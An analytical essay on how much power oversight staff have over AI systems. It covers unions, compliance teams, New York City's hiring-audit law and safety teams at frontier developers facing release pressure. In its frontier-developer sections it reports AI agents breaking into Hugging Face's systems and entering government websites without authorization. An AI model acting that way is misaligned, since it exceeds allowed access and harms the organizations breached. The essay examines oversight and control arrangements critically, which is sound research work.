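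I find no conflict between these two arguments if someone neutral judges the evidence.

The union has a reason to look for faults, and the arbitrator has no stake in the findings. This arrangement fails when a fault doesn't affect union members. For example, Politico's journalists would have had much less reason to test software that set advertising prices.

A new Politico product may test how far the notice clause reaches. In November 2026, according to Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*, Politico began letting a small group of subscribers use its energy reporting inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Subscribers could again get AI summaries that no editor has seen, but another company's chatbot would write them. Whether the clause applies would depend partly on whether the product materially affects journalists' duties.

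### Do unions slow the adoption of technology?

Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that union efforts to limit AI will slow wage and economic growth. Malone quotes him as urging unions to push for better programs for displaced workers instead.

The evidence from earlier technologies is mixed. In *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* (2017), Daniel Bradley, Incheol Kim and Xuan Tian compared American firms where a union had narrowly won an election with firms where it had narrowly lost. Three years later, the firms where the union had won were producing about 9% fewer patents. The two groups should be otherwise similar, so this is fairly good evidence that unionization caused the difference. But patents measure how much a firm invents, and most firms buy their AI from other companies. Jeffrey Keefe's *Do Unions Influence the Diffusion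 of Technology?* (1991) found no significant effect of unions on the use of advanced manufacturing equipment.

Survey evidence suggests that unions don't keep monitoring software out of workplaces. In a 2024 survey by Hertel-Fernandez, union members were 33% more likely than other workers to report regular automated monitoring, and 82% more likely to report that software regularly assigned their schedules or tasks. Employers may use more of this software in unionized workplaces, or union members may be more aware of it, for example because their contract requires notice.

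McClatchy could provide a better test of how union contracts affect AI use, because it uses the same AI tool at papers with and without a contract. Comparing how quickly each paper adopted the tool, and how many corrections its AI-assisted stories needed, would give some idea of whether the contracts delayed adoption, improved the tool's output or did neither.

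## How much power compliance and responsible-AI teams have

Compliance officers cannot take their employer to arbitration the way Politico's journalists could. Neither can responsible-AI staff, who look for unfair or unsafe behavior in a company's AI systems. When either group finds a fault, it has to get other people in the firm to act on it, and those people may have deadlines to meet.

In banks, insurers and many other large firms, the business unit that uses an AI system is responsible for its risks. At an insurer, for example, the claims director is responsible for the claims software. Control functions such as compliance, legal, security and the responsible-AI team write rules, advise the business unit and sometimes approve its plans. Internal audit later checks whether everyone fulfilled their responsibilities and reports to the board.

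A firm can set all this up and still give its control staff almost no say. Whether they have power or can only advise depends mostly on five things.

| Source of power | What control staff can do with it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A veto | Hold up a launch until someone fixes the fault | The project manager thanks them for their comments and launches |
| A budget | Pay for their own tests | They ask the project they are checking for money |
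| Access to systems | Read the logs and test the model themselves | They judge the system from the project manager's slides |
| A reporting line outside the unit they check | Take bad news to an executive who loses nothing by it | Their boss's bonus depends on the launch |
| Protection from dismissal | Refuse and keep their jobs | They weigh each objection against their careers |

A veto is of little use to staff who see only slides, because they will rarely find a reason to refuse. Staff with direct access but no veto can at least put their findings in writing, which makes it harder for an executive to claim later that nobody knew.

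The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer and to give the officer resources, access to the data processing and a direct line to top management. The employer may not dismiss or penalize the officer for doing the job. But the officer's tasks are to advise and monitor, and the regulation gives the officer no veto. The EU's AI Act creates no comparable post.

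### Winning over product teams one at a time

Responsible-AI staff may have none of the five. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people. Most worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without an ethics role.

Most product teams were friendly to the ethics staff, but the staff couldn't order anyone to change a product, so they had to persuade each team separately. One staff member asked around to find out whose opinion counted on a team before presenting results to it. Another rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product.

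Persuasion worked badly when a suggestion threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money, and teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when any change meant delay. Company targets were another obstacle. A former intern had to look for proof that the company would lose more money without a safeguard than with it, and saw none while he was there. His team also had three bosses in three months. Reorganizations like this particularly harm people who rely on persuasion, because they lose the relationships they have built, while people with a veto would still have it.

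Relying on persuasion may also direct checks to the wrong teams. Ethics staff worked closely with teams that cared about the subject and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't. A director without an ethics role told the interviewer that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team. Yet academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Ethics staff also took personal risks. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to one day find a serious problem around a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Several people said that colleagues from marginalized backgrounds faced more of this pressure.

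For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions at one technology organization in 2023. Its governance team had produced templates, workflows and training. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI (RAI) came up once, in passing. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organization made them mandatory. Another team filled them in after the work was finished, to show clients that it had complied.

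Nahar and colleagues then tested stories as a less demanding alternative to a mandate. In an experiment with 29 practitioners, those who read vivid stories about unexpected harms from systems like their own spent ten times as long looking for possible harms as those who read ordinary stories. The experiment measured attention during an exercise, so we don't know whether anyone later changed a product.

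### German agencies where control staff have a veto

Control staff can have much more power where a law requires their work. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six German agencies, all of whom had taken a course that Schmitz coordinated. The officials described well-established oversight of digital projects mainly where the law demands it. Data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility each had a dedicated unit or officer with the power to veto projects. Only one official knew of an AI-specific body with formal authority. The interviews took place before Germany passed its law implementing the AI Act.

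The vetoes had drawbacks. Officials often described the relationship between project teams and control staff as adversarial, and some cut back their projects before showing them to the reviewers. They may have dropped risky features, which is what a control should achieve, or useful ones to avoid an argument.

Reviews also happened only at particular moments, such as the start of a project or the use of a new kind of data, and mostly stopped after approval. An AI system that slowly gets worse in use wouldn't trigger a review. Officials reported better results when control staff sat on a project's steering team from the start. But a control officer who has helped design a system may be reluctant to criticize it later.

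### Requirements that developers find useful

Developers may take a legal requirement more seriously if they can see whom it helps. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop at an AI startup in November 2025. Three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner went through 14 requirements drawn from the AI Act. The startup's products weren't high-risk under the Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare.

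The developers liked the logging requirement because logs would help them trace errors that customers reported. They rated the benefit of formal technical documentation beyond compliance as "negligible". They generally gave high scores to requirements that helped users or themselves and low scores to those that mainly helped auditors and regulators. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos expect developers to treat the low-scoring requirements as box-ticking.

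Outsiders can't check a company without documents, and a documentation requirement that developers find useless may be the only one that lets a regulator catch them breaking the rules. Compliance and responsible-AI teams will therefore need more than persuasion to get developers to produce the documents that help outsiders most.

After the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for limited time and resources. Jarvers, who ran the workshop, was also the company's AI governance officer, so politeness would probably have made participants less likely to agree. Several participants also said they now saw more overlap between the rules and good product work, though politeness may have influenced that answer.

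### What a few interviews can establish

Researchers can usually learn what happens from a small sample, but they can't estimate well how often it happens. Suppose 10% of ethics staff have faced retaliation. Interviews with 25 randomly chosen staff would turn up at least one case 93% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁵), but six interviews would turn up none 53% of the time (0.9⁶). If seven of eight randomly chosen developers say that governance competes for their time, the true share among all developers could be from about half to nearly all.

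None of these samples was random. Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who talked may have had more complaints than those who declined, or the people with the worst experiences may have been afraid to speak. The startup's eight participants were most of its development team, so they describe that team well but tell us little about other kinds of companies, such as banks.

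*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025 and found that responsible-AI work had become more professional but that organizational support for it remained uneven. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. If people who care about responsible AI are more likely to volunteer for such research, most of the interview studies will share that bias, and doing more of them won't fully correct it.

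I trust these studies on how control staff lose arguments, because people in quite different organizations describe it happening in similar ways. But we can't learn from them what share of companies ignore their control staff, or whether giving those staff a veto would make AI systems safer.

### How a hiring law became paperwork

The German interviews suggest that a legal duty gives control staff power. New York City's Local Law 144 is a case where the duty was mostly to produce a document. Since July 2023, employers in the city may use certain software to choose among candidates for jobs or promotions only if they

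- have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex and race every year,
- post a summary of the results on their website, and
- tell candidates that they use it.

Under New York City's Local Law 144, the auditor compares how often different groups succeed. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 can post it and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply. A compliance officer can therefore cite the law to delay a tool until it has been audited, but not to block a tool because it did badly in the audit.

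She may not get even that far, because the employer largely decides whether the law applies. The law covers software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's score alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties. If a personnel director writes that the score counts for 30% of the decision, experience for 35% and the interview for 35%, the software is probably exempt, whatever recruiters do in practice.

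For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Most of the employers were included because they hire Cornell University graduates, so the results are less informative about warehouses or restaurants.

Most of the 391 employers may still have obeyed the law. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a posted audit doesn't use such software, has decided that the law doesn't cover it, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from all sources. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

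The results that employers did post looked good. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386 measurements. But some auditors told researchers in a related study that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Wright and colleagues suggest that a company's lawyers may advise against posting, because a posted audit can become evidence in a discrimination case.

Suppose a lawyer thinks that posting a bad result raises the chance of a $5 million case by one percentage point, an expected cost of $50,000. If the city counts one violation a day, the maximum fine for not posting is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the city catches one offender in 50, the expected fine is about $11,000, so she advises against posting. She would change her advice if the city caught more than about one in 11.

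Missing data can also make a posted result look better than it is. In the example from Gerchick and colleagues, suppose another 50 applicants, all women, didn't state their sex, and ten of them advanced. The women's rate would then be 50 out of 150, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratios in many posted audits could fall below 0.8 in this way.

### What the state's auditors found

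In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law in the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

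The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Even if the hotline worked, few job seekers would know that software had ranked them, let alone that the law covered it.

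The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better reviews of posted audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, so employers that post nothing still face little risk of enforcement. The department has had new leadership since January 2026. The first initiatives described in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* concern consumer fees and subscriptions.

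The law did have some effect inside companies. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City but still used it elsewhere. Presumably someone there had persuaded a manager that the software wasn't worth the audit.

### Can more regulation reduce control?

Frimpong (2026) proposes in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that more regulation can leave firms with less control over their AI. Under this hypothesis, the added rules and committees themselves weaken control, whereas decoupling only separates a policy from daily practice.

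As regulation grows, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans might divide responsibility among its technology, compliance, legal, data and operations staff until nobody clearly owns the decision. It might also set up committees that look good to a regulator but can't stop anything, and buy software and compliance tools from vendors whose systems it can't inspect. When the model starts to go wrong, people could then wait for one another because each fears being blamed for acting alone. Frimpong expects this effect of regulation to be strongest where AI is complex, firms depend on vendors, and control staff have no veto.

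All of this is plausible, but Frimpong offers no data. The paper presents a theory and six propositions for others to test, and it doesn't argue against regulation. The studies of forms and hiring audits give the theory only partial support. They describe rules that added little control, but inversion requires that firms had more control before the rules took effect, and none of the studies measured that.

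Some evidence suggests that regulation can help oversight, and that some problems linked to regulation have other causes. The German agencies had strong control units mainly where the law required them. The startup's developers expected that the logs required by the AI Act would give them a clearer view of their own system. Firms also buy AI from vendors for reasons unrelated to regulation, mainly because building it themselves costs more. Regulators concentrate on banks and hospitals, which already have complicated systems and many departments, so a simple comparison would make regulation look responsible for problems that existed before it.

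Adding control units doesn't have to slow a firm down. Suppose five units share responsibility for a system, and each has an 80% chance of having someone ready to act within an hour of a failure. If all five must agree to switch the system off, they can do so within the hour 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If any one unit can switch it off alone, the figure is over 99.9%. The loss of control that Frimpong fears therefore depends on how a firm divides authority, and regulation often leaves that decision to the firm.

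A firm could test the hypothesis by running drills before and after a new rule applies and timing how long its staff take to stop a system. Many of the AI Act's duties don't start until December 2027, so researchers have about a year to take the first measurements.

### How control staff play politics

Control staff also have their own interests. Nobody seems to have measured how often these distort AI oversight, so most of what follows is inference from their incentives.

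Compliance and responsible-AI teams may block too much because they take the blame for bad approvals and get little credit for good ones. Suppose a tool would earn the firm $1 million but has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million loss. Approving it is worth $950,000 to the firm on average. The compliance officer who approves it gets none of this, but she might lose her job if the loss occurs, which would cost her $300,000. Approving the tool therefore costs her up to $3,000 on average, and if refusing costs her nothing, she refuses.

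A reviewer who depends on the goodwill of the director who wants the tool may approve too much. If the chance of a loss were 50%, signing would cost her $150,000 and the firm $1.5 million on average. A director who could do $200,000 of damage to her career could still get her to sign.

Protecting her from dismissal for refusals and honest mistakes would reduce both pressures, though it would also give her less reason to be diligent. The company could also give her a deadline, require written reasons for a refusal, and let the director appeal to a named executive who can overrule her only in writing. A groundless refusal would then embarrass her, and an executive who overruled a sound one would share the blame. Slow or automatic refusals can hurt oversight as well as profit, because employees who expect them have a reason to use unapproved tools.

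Control units may also compete to lead AI oversight, which can bring budget, staff and access to the board. Security staff can present AI as a matter of data leaks, lawyers as a matter of liability, and the responsible-AI team as a matter of fairness. Each description is partly true and makes a different unit the natural leader. The winner's specialty then affects what reviewers look for. If the privacy team designs the review, reviewers will probably check where the data go but may never check how often the output is wrong. After an incident, the same units may all say that another unit was responsible for AI.

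Finally, control staff can trade approvals. A compliance head might wave through a sales chatbot if the sales director supports her request for two more staff. If the new staff catch worse problems elsewhere, the trade could improve oversight overall. Ali and colleagues didn't report trades like this, but they found ethics staff who asked product teams to pay for fairness work out of project budgets, and who limited their requests to engineers to keep the engineers' goodwill. People in that position have good reason to let a small fault pass so that they can object to a larger one later.

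The files would show only an ordinary approval. Internal audit could look for such trades by having an outside reviewer, who isn't told which department requested each system, reassess a sample of approved systems.

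## How safety teams fare against release pressure at AI developers

If an insurer's compliance officer lets a faulty system through, the harm mostly falls on the insurer and its customers. A similar mistake at OpenAI, Anthropic or another developer of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models could hurt people who have never dealt with the company. These companies take safety seriously enough to fund it. Lopatto and Field, reporting for The Verge on court testimony in 2026, put OpenAI's safety staff at about 200. But a launch is worth far more to these companies than a new claims tool is to an insurer.

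### Who gains from a launch

A new model brings a company revenue and prestige immediately, while any harm may come later and fall on outsiders. In an example with invented figures, a company could spend three more months on safety work before a launch. The delay would cost the company $3 billion and cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. A disaster would do $1 trillion of damage to the public, but lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company only $100 billion. On average, the delay is worth $10 billion to the public but only $1 billion to the company, which is less than the $3 billion it would cost, so the company launches without the extra safety work.

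Employees who own shares have the same financial reasons as the company to avoid the delay. An engineer with $5 million in shares would lose about $15,000 from the delay and gain about $5,000 from the lower risk. If she can sell soon after the launch, later harm matters even less to her financially. She is also one of the few people who know how the safety tests went.

Executives can reply that a delay achieves little if a rival releases a similar model anyway. A delay that cut the chance of a disaster by only a fifth of a percentage point would be worth $2 billion to the public, which is less than it costs the company. OpenAI adopted a version of this argument in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company said it might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The argument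 can be correct, but each company judges for itself whether a rival's model is similar, and its rivals can use the same argument.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments, and other teams need it to train the next product. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

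In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

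OpenAI said at the time that it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its other research. Lopatto and Field report that Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, similarly said in court in 2026 that other teams were doing some of the dissolved team's research.

The promise was also hard to enforce because nobody had said when the team would get the computing power. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023, it owed the team 20 by mid-2027 and could have provided five a year or all 20 in the last year. A team leader whose request OpenAI refused in 2024 couldn't prove that the company had broken its promise. The 60 days' notice in the Politico journalists' contract was much easier to enforce.

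A safety requirement is harder to put off when it applies to every project. In August 2026 OpenAI made extra monitoring mandatory when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power required. A product team can't refuse it, because it is a condition of training. But OpenAI introduced the rule only after models that it wasn't monitoring had broken into another company's systems.

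That same month, OpenAI dissolved another safety group, the Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, says other groups took over its duties. The work may well continue, but safety staff who rely on persuasion lose their contacts in a reorganization, as the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed did.

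### What employees told Axios

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described them to Axios. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the models also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

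OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

We can't tell from the article how common these doubts are. It gives no number beyond "many," all the critics are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. Employees who own shares would lose money if their company held back its best models, so their warnings go against their financial interest. But safety staff have an interest in raising alarm, since it can bring them more people and influence.

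The companies' leaders acknowledge the danger. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead, whose team works on making models behave as intended, wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, quoting an essay by the company's chief executive. The disagreement Mills describes is mostly about whether executives will act on such statements when a launch is at stake.

One proposal is for developers to use their strongest models only internally. This would reduce the pressure to release them, but Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were unreleased and still being tested. A company can also use an internal model to speed up its own research, so it still has a reason to cut safety work short.

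### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

Outsiders can rarely compare what a developer tells the public with what it knows. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, could do so in the autumn of 2026 because it read both the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August.

One subject of the report was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to test each model and fix its faults. It also matters under Anthropic's own policy, which contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses it when two conditions hold:

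- The company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- AI doing the research is a plausible cause of the increase, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

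METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's sentence accurately stated its central estimate but left out the uncertainty. An employee who read the private version would have known the company might have crossed its own warning line, while a regulator who read the public version would have thought it hadn't. Self-interest could explain the difference, since such an admission is awkward. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and some investors would have welcomed news of faster progress. The wording may just reflect a habit of leaving out uncertainty when stating an estimate.

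The measurement is also very uncertain. Most of METR's team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The evidence therefore can't show whether the factor is above or below two, so whoever writes the report has a lot of discretion.

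In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this conclusion on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR's work may have influenced the change, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

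### Who can overrule each safeguard

Developers have several arrangements that are supposed to give safety staff real authority over a release. Someone can overrule or restrict each of them.

| Safeguard | Who can overrule or restrict it | Has it delayed or changed a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework with risk thresholds | Company leaders, who decide on the safety group's advice and can have the framework rewritten | It led OpenAI to pause work on one model before release |
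| Board safety committee | The board that defines its powers, and in practice the executives who supply its information | Yes, OpenAI's committee formally requested two delays |
| Internal audit | The executives or directors who choose what it examines | No public case |
| Outside review | The developer, which controls access and often publication | No public case |
| Whistleblower channel | Whoever receives the report and decides whether to act | No public case |

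Internal audits and whistleblower reports are usually secret, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that they have no effect.

#### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a published document that describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company must do before it continues. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, so the safety staff have a formal right to be heard but no veto.

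The framework led OpenAI to pause some training and testing in the summer of 2026, after the company found early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at that level.

But the framework contained no safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticizes OpenAI's change from nonprofit control to a more conventional company, points out that OpenAI was improvising them while Astra was waiting. By 28 August OpenAI had restarted its largest training run. When safety staff write the requirements for a finished model, both they and the people pressing them to hurry know how much each requirement will delay it.

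In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This is the clearest public case of staff delaying a release, but it is less clear how much power they would have had at a calmer time. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorization, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day.

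Staff had reacted differently before the Hugging Face attack. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. No public evidence shows whether deadlines influenced these decisions, but they suggest that a release threshold helps little if nobody treats warning signs during testing as a reason to stop.

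#### Board committees

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power than the company's safety staff. Roth reported in *OpenAI has a new safety team* that when OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would review. Altman left the committee that September, and Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

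OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, and the committee can halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this power in 2025, when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. They also required the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security.

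Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the company won, that the committee had formally requested delays twice and met no resistance. He added that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He was under oath, but he had some reason to describe the oversight favorably because OpenAI's conduct was at issue. He gave few details, so we don't know how long the delays lasted or what changed during them.

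In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has formal authority but may lack the information it needs for real authority. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff, and its members work part-time. Every member except Kolter also sits on the board of the company the committee oversees. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to add a second director who serves only the nonprofit, and as of September it hadn't named one. It isn't public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier security failures before the attack on Hugging Face.

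Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have ordered an outside review of the August report but had not.

#### Internal audit and outside review

Internal auditors could check whether a company follows its own framework, which takes less expertise than judging whether a model is dangerous. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that such a check might have caught. Between May 2025 and April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons weren't running on these chats. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself in the August report, and nothing suggests that release pressure caused it. An auditor could have found the fault by sending a test message,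 but nobody at the company fixed it for eleven months.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with new laws, provides for "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" and information security audits. It doesn't mention an internal audit of release decisions.

Outside reviewers depend on the company for access, though not for their careers. Anthropic could veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it redacted nothing. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

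METR had much better access for its study of acceleration, including staff interviews and scores for unreleased models, and it had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold details that could help other developers speed up. That concern is legitimate, and Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. But readers have to trust METR's judgment on evidence they can't see, and a company that disliked the result could decline the next review.

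Neither review could have stopped a launch, since METR was examining a report on models that already existed. An outside reviewer could delay a release only by finishing the review beforehand, and only if the company had promised in advance to wait.

#### Whistleblower channels

An employee who thinks that executives are ignoring a danger can report it to the board, a regulator or the press, but she risks her job and perhaps her shares. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they didn't promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the condition. For an engineer with $5 million in shares, even a 5% chance of losing them for speaking out would have meant an expected loss of $250,000.

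The people who spoke to Axios avoided this risk by staying anonymous, but anonymity makes their claims harder to check. A formal channel can solve the problem if the person who receives the reports can examine the evidence and protect the source. At a company where the directors own shares too, that person may need to be from outside the company.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

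Three American states have passed laws that make some of these voluntary arrangements mandatory. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the Illinois audit rule.

| State and law | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and respect whistleblower protections |
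| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year |

California's law forbids developers to retaliate against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and regularly pass their reports on to directors. An engineer in another department gets less from these rules, even if she notices the problem herself. The danger must also be catastrophic, which roughly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An employee who only thinks the tests were rushed may not be protected.

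None of the three laws seems to require a regulator's approval before a release or to give safety staff a veto. The fines are also small for companies of this size. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, while the delay in the example cost the company $3 billion. A compliance officer can still cite the law in an argument, because a public finding that the company broke its own safety framework would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

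Enforceable promises also give a company a reason to promise less. OpenAI can face penalties in California if it breaks its Frontier Governance Framework, which Not For Private Gain calls a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop further development of a model at the Critical level until it has safeguards. It also covers models used only inside the company, while the Frontier Governance Framework mostly covers models released to others. OpenAI describes the Frontier Governance Framework as a baseline for meeting legal requirements and says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Safety staff can still appeal to the stricter document, but they would have less legal backing if executives ignored it.

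In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. That wording could limit the Illinois audits as well. If the auditors only check whether a company kept its promises, they could find nothing wrong with a release that no outside expert had seen.
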